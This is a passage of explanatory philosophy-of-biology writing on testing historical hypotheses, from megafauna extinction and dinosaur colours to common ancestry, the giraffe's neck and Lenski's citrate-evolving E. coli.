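That window ends before most archaeologists think people reached the Americas. The mismatch may come from the method, since the dates depend on assumed mutation rates and generation times. Even so, it weakens the case for a single worldwide cause. Surviving species are also an indirect guide to those that died out.

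In 2024 James Chatters and colleagues analysed isotopes in the bones of an infant who died in Montana about 12,800 years ago. Allowing for breastfeeding, they estimated that mammoth made up about 40 per cent of the mother's diet. In 2025 Luciano Prates and colleagues reported that extinct large mammals had been the main prey at archaeological sites in southern South America before about 11,600 years ago. These findings make hunting a credible cause of the extinctions, though people can eat a species regularly without exterminating it.

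There is now less evidence that people in Australia butchered animals that have since gone extinct. In 1980 Mike Archer and colleagues interpreted a cut in the leg bone of an extinct kangaroo as a sign of butchery. Archer and another team re-examined the bone in 2025 and concluded that someone had made the cut long after the animal died, when the bone had dried and cracked.

In support of climate as the cause, Mathew Stewart and colleagues reported in 2021 that large animals in North America declined as temperatures fell, and that their numbers showed no lasting relationship with human numbers. They estimated both populations roughly from the number of radiocarbon dates from each period, which also depends on what archaeologists chose to dig up and test. The moa died out when very few people were around, so a weak relationship with human numbers is poor evidence that people were harmless.

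The last mammoths are a better example for anyone who doubts overkill. They lived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago. In 2024 Marianne Dehasque and colleagues compared 21 mammoth genomes and found that the island population had once fallen to at most eight breeding animals, then recovered to 200 or 300. Like the moa population, it was not in decline before it vanished; it had been stable for some 6,000 years. The oldest known signs of people on the island date from a few centuries after the last mammoth, and nobody knows what killed the mammoths. The sudden end of a stable population is therefore not evidence that people caused it unless something else shows they were there at the time.

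Overall, the evidence favours a large human role in many Pleistocene extinctions more strongly than Currie's doubts might suggest. It does not show that people were the main cause everywhere. Where hunting and climate reinforced each other, neither may have been enough to cause an extinction alone.

### Turner's lost bet

Some of these questions may never be answered. Derek Turner defended this pessimism in the 2000s by appealing to local underdetermination. Two rival hypotheses are locally underdetermined when the present evidence supports them equally, neither is simpler or explains more, and background knowledge gives some reason to think that no future evidence will favor either one. The problem is local because it concerns one question, unlike a general doubt about whether the past happened at all.

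The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the danger with a ball released from the rim of a bowl. The ball always comes to rest at the bottom, so you can't tell from its final position where it started. Processes such as fossilisation can similarly erase differences. Cleland may be right that events usually leave more traces than we need to infer that they happened, but that is little help if the relevant traces have decayed.

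Turner's example was the colour of dinosaurs, which he predicted scientists would probably never discover. In 2008 Jakob Vinther and colleagues showed that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes, tiny structures that contain pigment and whose shape and density vary with colour in living birds. In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, Turner (2015) concedes that his prediction failed and describes later research. In 2010 one team found only the melanosomes associated with reddish-brown to yellow pigment in the tail of *Sinosauropteryx*, a small feathered dinosaur, and inferred that it had chestnut or reddish-brown stripes. Another team concluded that *Anchiornis* had a grey and dark body, a reddish crown and white limb feathers with black tips.

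The method can mislead. Melanosomes shrink when feathers are heated under high pressure to imitate fossilisation. One team concluded that *Archaeopteryx* had black wing feathers, but a later chemical analysis of a whole feather suggested that the feather was lighter, with dark edges and tips. In 2015 Turner still thought it was unclear whether scientists would ever learn much about dinosaur skin. A year later Vinther and colleagues used pigment traces in the skin of *Psittacosaurus*, a small plant-eater, to argue that the animal was dark above and pale below.

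Turner denies that his mistake justifies general optimism. One success is little evidence that other questions can be answered, and it raises finer ones, such as whether hatchlings had the same colours as adults. He also distinguishes betting that existing methods will not answer a question from betting that no future method will. Before 2008 it was safe to bet against existing methods. Betting against all future methods was much riskier, though Turner still thinks it reasonable for some questions, such as the exact number of tyrannosaurs alive when the asteroid struck. In 2021 Charles Marshall and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 adults were alive at any one time, with a plausible range from 1,300 to 328,000. The estimate is informative, but its range is so wide that Turner's bet on the exact number still looks safe.

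Currie borrows a reply to the bowl example from the philosopher Ben Jeffares. A real bowl may have dust in it, and the ball would leave a trail. Perfect erasure requires a system closed to outside influences, and such systems are rare in nature. The loss of one trace is therefore not enough to show that the information is lost, though people may be unable to read the traces that remain.

### What speculative stories can do

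Currie and Sterelny's *In defence of story-telling* argues that speculation helps researchers find evidence they would otherwise overlook. Its main example is the Lewis chessmen, a set of medieval pieces, mostly of walrus ivory, discovered in Scotland in the nineteenth century. The writer Nancy Marie Brown proposed that they were made by Margret the Adroit, an Icelandic carver named in a bishop's saga. No direct evidence links her to the pieces, but the proposal makes the saga relevant to their origin and gives researchers a reason to compare the ivory's chemistry and carving style with other work that might be hers.

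A similar step has already worked in palaeontology. Researchers simulated a sauropod, one of the giant long-necked dinosaurs, on a computer, using guesses about its muscles. The simulation predicted how the animal walked, and fossil trackways matched the prediction. The trackways already existed, but researchers learned from the speculative model what to look for in them.

Currie and Sterelny also defend coherence against the charge that it is too easy to achieve. They argue that a story has to fit everything known about the period, and that fewer stories do as knowledge grows. Currie's example in *Hot-Blooded Gluttons* is sauropod growth. Sauropods grew from about 5 kilograms to about 50,000 in some 20 years, which seems too fast for a cold-blooded animal. A warm-blooded giant would have needed enormous amounts of food, so any account of its metabolism must also explain how it ate enough.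 Swallowing plants unchewed would have helped, as would a long neck that could reach food without the whole body moving. Evidence about feeding therefore bears on body temperature, which does not fossilize.

This defence succeeds when a story implies something that its rival does not, and the material needed to check that implication still exists. The suggestion that moa were already declining met both conditions. It gave researchers a reason to compare the DNA of older and younger birds, and the results counted against it. Overkill likewise made the dates of Caribbean sloths important. A speculation can be useful in this way even if it is false, so Currie can doubt overkill and still recommend pursuing it.

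In other cases the defence only postpones the problem. Currie and Sterelny admit that some speculations have led nowhere so far, such as attempts to recover the specific meaning of Palaeolithic figurines, or the idea that sauropods changed their metabolism as they grew. But "so far" has no time limit, so no amount of failure would show that a speculation will never lead to evidence. Currie concedes that his optimism is often imprecise, in that he expects researchers to learn a great deal about the past but can't say which questions they will answer. That may justify funding work on the Pleistocene, but it gives no reason to believe any particular account of why diprotodon died out.

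Growing background knowledge rules out many stories, but it too helps to choose between hunting and climate only if it fits one better than the other. In the meantime, an untested story can do harm. Responding to Turner, Currie accepts that speculation may reinforce prejudices, and notes that some researchers distrust the overkill hypothesis because it fits a picture of humans as natural exterminators. In Australia, the hypothesis at least gives researchers something to look for, such as a securely dated diprotodon bone that was cut while fresh, though there is no guarantee that one survives.

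## Common ancestry and the giraffe's neck

A giraffe's neck is about two metres long but has only seven bones, the same number as the neck of a human, an elephant or nearly any other mammal. Biologists explain the number by common ancestry, meaning that giraffes inherited it from an ancestor they share with other mammals. They explain the length by natural selection, in which an inherited trait becomes more common because the animals that have it leave more offspring. The usual story is that animals with longer necks could reach more food. The evidence for common ancestry is much stronger than the evidence for any particular story about the length. A shared ancestor leaves matching features in many living species, whereas the advantage that a slightly longer neck gave some animal seven million years ago may have left no trace.

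### Why useless similarities are better evidence

Sharks and dolphins both have torpedo-shaped bodies, which help large animals swim fast. Selection could have produced this shape in each group separately, so it reveals little about their ancestry. In *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin’s Origin*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) contrasts this shape with the tailbone, which monkeys and humans share. Humans have no use for a tailbone, so selection gives no reason to expect one in a species without tailed ancestors. Darwin had made the same point in *On the Origin of Species*, where he called adaptive characters "almost valueless" for working out descent.

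*Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry* (Sober and Steel, 2015) makes the argument exact by using the law of likelihood, which compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis. Let p be the probability that a species has a certain feature. If two species have separate ancestors, the probability that both have it is p × p. If they share a very recent ancestor, one will almost certainly have the feature if the other does, so the probability is about p. The shared feature therefore favours common ancestry by a factor of about p/(p × p), or 1/p. Suppose a large swimming animal has a 1 in 2 chance of evolving a torpedo shape whatever its ancestry, while a species has only a 1 in 100 chance of having a tailbone it doesn't need. The shared shape then favours common ancestry by a factor of about 2, and the shared tailbone by a factor of about 100.

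Both factors shrink the longer ago the common ancestor lived, because each lineage has had more time to change. In Sober and Steel's simplest model the ratio is 1 + ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−2rt), where t is the time since the ancestor lived and r is the rate at which the feature changes. The exponential term falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. When it reaches 0.04, a feature with p = 0.01 favours common ancestry by a factor of about 5, and one with p = 0.5 by a factor of only 1.04.

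Darwin's rule has an exception. Selection often preserves a feature that already works by eliminating individuals that depart from it. This stabilising selection slows change. If it halves r in the example, the exponential term rises from 0.04 to 0.2, and the rarer feature favours common ancestry by a factor of about 21 instead of 5. A useful feature can therefore be better evidence than a useless one if it was unlikely to arise twice and selection has since kept it the same. Sober and Steel suggest that this is true of the bones that Darwin found in the same arrangement in a human hand, a bat's wing and a porpoise's fin. In the same passage, Darwin mentioned the equal number of neck bones in giraffes and elephants.

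Similarity can even count against common ancestry under unusual conditions. For example, two lineages of animals might both now be medium-sized, where selection makes small animals medium but keeps large ones large in the first lineage, and makes large animals medium but keeps small ones small in the second. Suppose an ancestor had a 49 per cent chance of being small, a 49 per cent chance of being large and a 2 per cent chance of being medium. A single ancestor could have had medium descendants in both lineages only if it was medium itself, which has a probability of 0.02. With separate ancestors the probability is about 0.51 × 0.51, or 0.26, so the similarity favours separate ancestry by a factor of 13.

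Casey Helgeson objects in *Modus Darwin reconsidered* (2018) that the step from similarity to common ancestry is too limited to support Darwin's conclusions, and that Darwin did not reason this way. But biologists need not rely on isolated similarities. Common ancestry should also produce groups within groups, because closer relatives have shared more of their history. Separate origins can explain a single similarity much more easily than they can explain this pattern.

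### Testing the common ancestry of all life

Humans, oak trees and bacteria have few visible features in common. The traditional argument that they share an ancestor is that nearly all organisms use the same genetic code, the rules by which cells translate the letters of DNA into the amino acids that make up proteins. But experiments have found that some amino acids bind to the letter sequences that encode them, so chemistry might have pushed separate origins of life towards similar codes. Nobody has a good enough model of how codes evolve to calculate how probable that is.

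In *A formal test of the theory of universal common ancestry* (2010), the biochemist Douglas Theobald used proteins to test whether all life shares a common ancestor, because biologists already had well-developed models of how proteins change. He compared the sequences of 23 proteins found throughout life in 12 species: four bacteria, four archaea (another group of single-celled organisms) and four eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi). One family tree containing all 12 species represented common ancestry, and two or more unconnected trees represented separate origins. For each hypothesis he calculated how probable the real sequences would be, with a penalty for extra adjustable parameters, since these can make any model fit better.

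The single tree scored best on every measure. The next-best hypothesis gave bacteria a separate origin, and Theobald put the odds against it at least at 10 to the power 2,860 to one. A separate origin for humans scored even worse. Single ancestry also scored best when he let each protein have its own tree, which allowed for early organisms passing genes to neighbours as well as to offspring. These results don't imply that life began only once. Other origins may have left no surviving descendants, or early populations may have merged by exchanging genes.

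Those enormous odds compare only the models Theobald wrote down. Proteins that do the same job might have become similar without sharing an ancestor, and Koonin and Wolf argued in *The common ancestry of life* (2010) that his test could not detect this. They generated 100 sets of 20 artificial sequences. At each position, they drew each sequence's amino acid independently from the same frequencies, taken from a position in real proteins, so the sequences resembled one another but had no history of descent. They then split each set in half. In all 100 cases, one tree for the whole set scored better on the test than a separate tree for each half.

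Theobald replied in 2011 in *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure*. He constructed four highly similar sequences whose similarities pointed to conflicting family trees, and his test favored separate origins for them. He also fitted Koonin and Wolf's model to the real proteins, where it did even worse than separate origins. Real proteins show groups within groups, which a model of similarity alone cannot reproduce. He also argued that Koonin and Wolf's artificial sequences were not a counterexample, because a tree whose branches all start from one point would generate the same kind of data.

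de Oliveira Martins and Posada (2016), in *Infinitely long branches and an informal test of common ancestry*, answered that the artificial data match such a tree only if its branches are infinitely long, in which case nothing of the ancestor survives in its descendants. They ran a simpler simulation with eight unrelated sequences drawn from one pool of amino acids, and Theobald's test wrongly favoured common ancestry more than 97 per cent of the time. In *Testing for universal common ancestry* (2014) they had already pointed out that he used the same alignment for both hypotheses. An alignment lines up the sequences to make them match as well as possible, which can make unrelated sequences look related.

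The critics seem right about the test. Theobald's reply shows that the real proteins have a family structure, but much of that structure could lie within each of the three groups (bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes) rather than connect them. Anyone worried about convergence would want to exclude a model in which each group has its own tree and a shared function pushes the groups towards similar sequences, but Theobald's comparison doesn't include one.

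Koonin and Wolf themselves consider the evidence for universal common ancestry overwhelming, and one of their reasons is evidence against convergence. For about a tenth of known enzyme functions, different organisms use proteins with no detectable similarity in sequence or structure. A protein therefore doesn't need one particular sequence to do a given job, and it would be extraordinary if more than 100 universal proteins had converged on such similar sequences.

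Later tests use evidence on which convergence and common descent make different predictions. If two groups descend from one ancestor, their early members should have been more alike than their living members are, whereas convergence implies the reverse. In 2013 Timothy White and colleagues reconstructed ancestral sequences for several major groups of eukaryotes and found that the ancestors were more alike. Such reconstructions depend on a model of how sequences change, and this test did not extend to bacteria. De Oliveira Martins and Posada proposed scrambling the order of positions in one group's sequences, realigning them and checking whether the real sequences match better than the scrambled ones. In simulations, this method separated related from unrelated sequences well. In 2016 David Baum and colleagues applied a range of tests to primates, including one that corrected for similar ways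 of life, and rejected both the hypothesis that primate species had separate origins and the hypothesis that primate families did.

### Tiktaalik and the older footprints

Common ancestry also implies that intermediate animals once existed, and in one famous case palaeontologists chose in advance where to look for one. In the late 1990s, the oldest good skeletons of four-limbed animals came from rocks about 365 million years old, while the fish most like them had lived about 380 to 385 million years ago. Neil Shubin, Ted Daeschler and Farish Jenkins wanted rocks of intermediate age that had formed in shallow fresh water and were now exposed at the surface. They found such rocks on a geological map of the Canadian Arctic and began searching there in 1999.

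In 2004, on Ellesmere Island, the team uncovered *Tiktaalik*, which had lived about 375 million years ago. It had scales and fins like a fish, but its flat head could move separately from its shoulders, and its fins contained bones corresponding to an upper arm, a forearm and part of a wrist. The retrodiction was successful, and it was risky because the team could easily have spent several expensive seasons in the Arctic and found only ordinary fish.

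In 2010 Grzegorz Niedźwiedzki and colleagues described footprints from a quarry at Zachełmie in Poland, in rocks they dated to about 395 million years ago. Some of the prints seemed to show toes. If the team identified them correctly, animals with limbs were walking roughly 20 million years before *Tiktaalik*, which must then have been a late survivor of an older kind of animal. Not everyone accepts the identification. In 2011 Heather King and colleagues filmed a living lungfish walking along the bottom of a tank on its fins, and argued that fish could have made some of the early trackways. Spencer Lucas later suggested that the Polish marks were feeding traces or nests.

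The footprints cast more doubt on when limbs evolved than on whether fish and four-limbed animals share an ancestor. Shubin's team chose its rocks on the assumption that limbs had evolved in the gap between the known fossils. If that was wrong, the team was lucky that such an animal still existed when the Arctic rocks formed. But an animal with this mixture of features would be surprising at any date if fish and four-limbed animals had separate origins. The find is still good evidence for common ancestry, even if the story of when and where fish came ashore has to change.

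### Using ancestry to test a story about selection

Once biologists know how species are related, they can use the relationships to check claims about why a trait evolved. Sober takes an example from Darwin. The skull bones of an unborn mammal meet at loose joints called sutures, which let the head squeeze through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles also have sutures, and they only have to break out of an egg. This counts against the claim that sutures evolved because they made birth easier.

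The birds and reptiles share ancestors with mammals, and the history that requires the fewest changes is that those ancestors already had sutures and laid eggs. Sutures would then have existed long before live birth, so they cannot have evolved to assist it, however indispensable they are now. The example also shows that a convincing account of what a trait does today can be wrong about its origin.

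### The charge of telling just-so stories

In the 1970s the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused some evolutionary biologists of routinely making that mistake. He called their explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about how the leopard got its spots and the camel its hump. In 1979 he and the geneticist Richard Lewontin published the best-known version of the charge, "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm". A spandrel is the roughly triangular space left where two arches meet under a dome. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice hold mosaics that fit them beautifully, but the builders did not create the spaces for that purpose. They are a by-product of mounting a dome on arches.

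Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divided an animal into separate traits and assumed that selection had shaped each for a purpose. When one adaptive story failed, the biologists proposed another, or assumed that someone would eventually think of one. They seldom considered that a trait might have spread by drift (chance changes in how common it is), might be a side effect of selection on something else, or might result from how the body develops.

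One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near their nests and found that the resident male attacked it fiercely before the eggs were laid but much less afterwards. He explained that a male gains most from driving off rivals while another bird could still father his chicks. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the male might simply have learned by the later visits that the model was harmless. To check, Barash could have shown some males the model for the first time after the eggs were laid. When Eugene Morton and colleagues tried a similar experiment on eastern bluebirds, the males did not guard their mates in this way. Morton's team then suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in that species, so that males would risk too much by being possessive.

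That suggestion may be correct, and Gould had conceded that Barash's might be too. But the second explanation was designed to fit both sets of results, so neither set could test it. If biologists may always add another such explanation, no evidence can count against the claim that the behaviour is adaptive.

### The adaptationists' reply and Popper's retraction

Adaptationists answered that scientists in every field replace a failed hypothesis with a new one. Ernst Mayr argued in 1983 that biologists should try all plausible adaptive explanations before settling for chance, because chance is hard to demonstrate directly. John Maynard Smith had argued in 1978 that people who build models of adaptation assume that selection has been at work and test a specific claim about what it favoured and what limited it, not whether organisms are perfect. On this view, a story is a hypothesis, and it does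 not matter that somebody imagined it if it survives tests it could have failed.

This answers the complaint about storytelling, but only part of the complaint about alternatives. A biologist who tests five adaptive hypotheses against one another may learn which is best without learning whether the trait is an adaptation. Mayr's order of work makes this likely, because biologists would consider drift and side effects only after every adaptive hypothesis had failed, and an inventive biologist can keep thinking of new ones. It would be better to include a non-adaptive hypothesis from the start, as Gould and Lewontin did when they proposed that the bluebirds had got used to the model.

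Karl Popper had raised a more basic doubt in his autobiography, published in 1974, where he called Darwinism a "metaphysical research programme" rather than a testable theory. If "fit" just means "likely to survive", it is close to a tautology that the fit survive. He said that finding exactly three species of bacteria on Mars would not refute Darwinism, because biologists would say that only those three were well enough adapted to survive. He still thought the theory invaluable, because it suggested research that nobody would otherwise have done.

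Popper withdrew this judgement in a lecture at Cambridge in 1977. He now thought biologists could state natural selection in a testable form, and that in its strictest form it was false, since some traits spread by drift. His examples included industrial melanism, the spread of dark moths in woods blackened by soot. Michael Majerus later tested the accepted explanation by releasing nearly 5,000 peppered moths near Cambridge, where the air had become cleaner, and recording which ones disappeared. Birds ate a larger share of the dark moths than of the pale ones, as the explanation requires.

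Popper's two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. The general claim that every trait has some adaptive explanation is nearly impossible to refute, much as he feared, but the specific claim that birds find dark moths more easily on clean bark could easily have turned out false.

### Why giraffes have long necks

Jean-Baptiste Lamarck suggested in 1809 that giraffes had lengthened their necks by stretching for leaves and had passed the longer necks on to their young. Darwin discussed the neck at length only in the last edition of the *Origin*, in 1872. He argued that in a drought, animals that could reach even a few centimetres higher would survive more often. His critic St George Mivart had asked why other hoofed animals had not grown long necks too. Darwin answered that where one species could already browse above all the rest, only that species would gain much from growing taller.

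Biologists have since proposed other advantages, and each makes its own predictions.

| Proposed advantage | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Feeding above competitors | Higher branches offer more food per bite because shorter animals strip the lower ones |
| Winning fights between males | Males have longer necks than females for their size, and males with longer necks get more matings |
| Reaching water on long legs | Necks lengthened in step with legs |
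| Staying cool | Giraffes have more skin for their weight than other mammals do |
| Spotting predators | Taller animals notice lions sooner and survive more often |

In 1996, Robert Simmons and Lue Scheepers seriously challenged the feeding hypothesis. They pointed out that giraffes often eat from low shrubs in the dry season, when competition for food should be worst, and that females spend more than half their feeding time with their necks roughly horizontal. They proposed that necks grew long because males fight by swinging their heads at each other. A longer, heavier neck delivers a harder blow, and the winners mate more often.

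In 2007 Elissa Cameron and Johan du Toit reported an experiment on the feeding hypothesis. Giraffes in the Kruger region of South Africa get more leaf per bite from high branches, but that could be because trees put more growth into their upper shoots. Cameron and du Toit fenced some acacias to keep browsing animals away. After a full growing season, shoots on the fenced trees carried about the same amount of leaf at every height, while on unfenced trees the lower shoots had less. This suggests that shorter browsers cause the difference, rather than the trees' own growth. Feeding high therefore gives giraffes an advantage today, even if they do not always use it.

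Measurements of male and female giraffes are mostly evidence against the combat hypothesis. In 2009 Graham Mitchell and colleagues compared dead giraffes from Zimbabwe and found that body size accounted for nearly all the difference between male and female necks. In 2024 Douglas Cavener and colleagues measured Masai giraffes from photographs. Adult females had longer necks than males in proportion to their bodies, while males had thicker necks and longer forelegs. Supporters of the combat hypothesis could explain necks of equal proportions by saying that daughters inherit the genes that help their fathers fight, but they did not predict that females would have proportionally longer necks. Cavener's group suggested that females needed the extra reach to feed while pregnant or nursing. They proposed this after taking the measurements, so it needs to be tested separately.

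Fighting may still have shaped the thickness of the neck. In 2022 Shi-Qi Wang and colleagues described *Discokeryx*, a relative of giraffes that lived in China about 17 million years ago. It had a disc of bone on its head and very thick joints in its neck, apparently for ramming other animals. But its neck was not long, so the fossil shows that fighting mattered in some early relatives of the giraffe but does not explain the giraffe's long neck.

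The other proposals have less support. Mitchell and colleagues found that giraffes have about as much skin as other mammals of their weight, though a slender neck pointed at the sun may still absorb less heat. Giraffes must splay their front legs to drink, which counts somewhat against the water hypothesis. The predator hypothesis has had few direct tests.

A non-adaptive account would have to explain why the giraffe's long neck spread or persisted despite the energy it requires. Large size alone does not produce a long neck, since rhinoceroses are heavier than giraffes and have short necks. In 2025 Roger Seymour and Edward Snelling estimated that pumping blood up to the head takes about 16 per cent of a giraffe's energy, and that the figure would be about 21 per cent if the same height came from a longer neck on shorter legs. A trait that uses this much energy is unlikely to have spread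 by drift, but these estimates do not show which benefit outweighed the energy use.

### When an adaptive explanation counts as tested

The experiment with fenced acacias shows how giraffes benefit from feeding high now. As with the sutures in mammal skulls, a trait's current use doesn't establish why it evolved. Only evidence from the past can show whether feeding high caused the necks of giraffes' ancestors to lengthen.

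Fossils provide some of that evidence. In 2015 Melinda Danowitz and colleagues compared neck bones from living and extinct members of the giraffe family. They found that the front part of the bones lengthened first, by about seven million years ago, and the back part lengthened only later, in the line leading to modern giraffes. *Samotherium*, a relative from the earlier stage, had a neck about a metre long, roughly halfway between those of an okapi and a giraffe. The neck became shorter in some other branches of the family. Because the two stages of lengthening were so far apart in time, the giraffe's long neck may have no single explanation.

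If feeding above competitors drove the first stage, animals like *Samotherium* should have eaten leaves from trees. Grass and leaves leave different microscopic scratches and pits on teeth, and in 1988 Nikos Solounias and colleagues found that the teeth of one *Samotherium* species looked more like those of a grazer. This evidence covers only one species in the lineage, and tooth wear mainly records an animal's last few meals. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that high browsing began the process, and observing living giraffes could not have provided it.

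An adaptive explanation passes a test when it implies something that its rivals, including non-adaptive ones, make improbable, and researchers confirm it with evidence that could have contradicted it. An explanation is merely plausible if it only fits what biologists already knew when they thought of it. By this standard, the idea that feeding high benefits living giraffes is well supported, while the idea that combat caused the neck's length has done badly. The explanation of how the neck first began to lengthen is still only plausible, though more teeth and neck bones from that period could test it.

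## Replaying evolution with bacteria

Giraffes evolved once, so nobody can check how often animals like their ancestors would have ended up with long necks. Stephen Jay Gould, the critic of just-so stories, asked the same kind of question about the whole history of life in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding that history like a tape, wiping it and letting it run again from some early point. He expected each replay to produce a very different living world, almost certainly without humans. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski had started an experiment in which bacteria evolve in flasks, and biologists have since used its frozen samples to run actual replays on a small scale.

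### Gould and Conway Morris

Gould based his argument on the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of fossils about 500 million years old. He thought its animals had a wider range of basic body plans than all living animals do, and that nobody could have predicted which would survive. If others had survived, he argued, their descendants would look nothing like today's animals. Palaeontologists have since placed many of the strangest fossils among the early relatives of living groups, which weakens his example but does not settle what a replay would produce.

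Simon Conway Morris, who had helped to redescribe the fossils, replied by pointing to convergence, the separate evolution of similar features in different lineages, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. In *Evolution* (2010) he adds the rotating motor that some microbes use to swim, which evolved once in bacteria and again in archaea. He concludes that many evolutionary paths lead to the same few outcomes, so a replay would differ from our history mainly in its details.

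Neither side can win this argument from the history of life alone. Gould's claim is about how often replays would end as ours did, and we have seen only one run. Convergence is something like repeated trials within that run, but the lineages share ancestors and therefore many genes. It is also easy to collect examples of features that evolved repeatedly without counting those that evolved once, such as the elephant's trunk. Even a fair count would be hard to interpret. In 2006 Geerat Vermeij found that supposedly unique innovations tend to be older than repeated ones, as we would expect if other lineages had also evolved them and then vanished without trace.

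### Twelve populations in flasks

Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move one per cent of each culture into a fresh flask with a little glucose, and the bacteria divide six or seven times before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population, which they can revive later. These bacteria do not exchange genes, and all the flasks receive the same treatment, so the populations can diverge only through mutation, selection and drift.

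The twelve populations evolved similarly in many ways. All came to grow faster on glucose, improving quickly at first and then more slowly, and all evolved larger cells. At least three genes changed in every population. Conway Morris could reasonably cite these results in support of his view.

The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* cannot take up when oxygen is present, a trait microbiologists use to identify the species. For more than 30,000 generations no population used the citrate. By generation 31,500, about 0.5 per cent of the cells in one population could use it, though only weakly. Their share rose to 19 per cent and then fell to about 1 per cent, probably because competitors had become better at using glucose. Soon after generation 33,000, cells that used citrate better took over and the population grew several-fold. Citrate-eating contaminants had occasionally got into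 the flasks before, but these cells carried mutations found only in that population.

By then, each population had gone through billions of mutations, enough for every ordinary change of a single DNA letter to have occurred many times. One possible explanation for the delay was that the trait required an exceptionally rare kind of mutation, which could have happened at any time. The other was that the trait required a mutation that worked only in bacteria with an earlier mutation.

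### The 2008 replays

In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations by restarting evolution from the frozen samples. If the trait needed only a rare mutation, bacteria from every generation should acquire it at the same low rate. If it also depended on an earlier mutation, bacteria frozen after that mutation arose should acquire it more often than those frozen before.

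They ran three experiments. In the first, they followed Lenski's daily routine for about 3,700 generations with 72 populations, founded by bacteria from 12 points in the original population's history. In the other two, they spread huge numbers of cells, about 40 trillion in the third experiment alone, on plates where citrate was the only source of energy. They waited 59 days for colonies to appear in the second experiment and 45 days in the third.

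| Generation of the bacteria used | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 1,200 |
| 30,500 to 32,500 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 4 of 800 |

The table gives the number of cultures that produced citrate users. All 17 successes came from generation 20,000 or later, and 13 of them from generation 30,500 or later. Blount and colleagues shuffled the successes at random among the cultures to see how often they would fall so late by chance. They did in less than 1 per cent of shuffles for each of the first two experiments, and in about 8 per cent for the third. For all three experiments combined, the probability of such a late pattern arising by chance was below 1 in 10,000.

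The third experiment was the largest but provides the weakest evidence, because one strain from generation 20,000 succeeded twice. Even if every culture had the same chance of success, all eight successes would come from generation 20,000 or later about one time in 15. The case for an earlier mutation therefore depends on the three experiments together.

The team then retested seven of the strains that had succeeded. Two of 280 cultures of these strains produced citrate users, compared with none of 280 cultures of the ancestor. Including the earlier plates, 8.4 trillion ancestral cells had produced no citrate users. The later strains did not mutate faster in general, so the change had specifically made citrate use easier to evolve, though two successes are too few to show how much easier.

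Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, sequenced 29 strains and worked out what had happened. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but normally uses the gene only when there is no oxygen. A copying error had duplicated this gene and put the second copy next to a DNA switch that works when oxygen is present. By then the population had split into at least three branches, all of which contained bacteria capable of evolving the trait. Blount inferred that several earlier mutations had made the trait more likely to evolve.

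An earlier mutation can matter because a mutation's effect often depends on which others the cell already has, a dependence biologists call epistasis. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found a case of this when they put the duplication into strains from throughout the first 31,500 generations. The duplication slightly benefited even the original ancestor, but other mutations brought larger benefits and spread first, and the duplication was harmful in the bacteria that resulted. Early adaptation to glucose therefore delayed the evolution of citrate use, because the duplication had a good chance of spreading only after still more mutations, when improvement on glucose had slowed.

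### The same trait within weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the long wait was an artefact of Lenski's routine. His bacteria receive fresh glucose every day whether or not they can use citrate. Van Hofwegen's team gave some cultures only citrate. Others also got a little glucose or glycerol but went a week between transfers, so they spent most of their time starving, surrounded by citrate they could not use.

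The team isolated 46 independent citrate-using mutants, in as few as 12 to 100 generations. The four strains they sequenced had the same type of changes as Lenski's population, with extra copies of the transporter gene and, in the stronger citrate users, a new switch. Bacteria never acquired the trait if the gene had been deleted.

Some of these cultures used Lenski's ancestral strain and his citrate concentration. Within nine weeks, six of the 12 flasks had produced citrate users, so the trait does not always require thousands of generations of preparation. But five of those six flasks contained glycerol, and only one contained glucose, as Lenski's do. Another laboratory strain, K-12, produced citrate users in 15 of 16 flasks.

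Direct selection alone cannot explain the difference from Lenski's result. The 2008 plates also selected only for citrate use, yet trillions of ancestral cells produced no citrate users. In the weekly flasks, the survivors could regrow several times, which may have allowed cells with extra copies of the transporter gene to accumulate.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, report that Lenski and others consider these experiments irrelevant to how the trait arose in the long-term populations. This reply is fair, because the 2008 paper concerned evolution under Lenski's conditions and cited a citrate-using mutant Barry Hall found in 1982. But it also limits what Lenski's side can claim, because the trait was hard to evolve only under some conditions.

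Minnich and Hovde also point out that the transporter expels a smaller molecule, such as succinate, for each citrate it brings in. K-12 can detect the lost succinate and take it back up. Lenski's strain belongs to a group called *E. coli* B, in which the sensor is broken, so it needs another mutation to get around the fault. Minnich and Hovde put the chance of getting both mutations at about 1 in 100 trillion. Since roughly 100 trillion cells had lived by the time the trait evolved, they see no need for contingency to explain a single success.

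This is a version of the rare-mutation hypothesis, and it does not explain why later bacteria did better in the replays. The calculation also treats the two mutations as a single coincidence, although weak citrate users multiplied before the stronger form took over. The broken sensor is itself an accident in the history of strain B. If K-12 would quickly have succeeded in all twelve flasks, as Minnich and Hovde believe, the delay depended on a mutation that happened before Lenski's experiment began.

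### Two senses of contingency

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "contingency". In 2006 the philosopher John Beatty pointed out that Gould used the word in two senses. Sometimes Gould meant that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. At other times he meant that an outcome would have been different without a particular earlier event.

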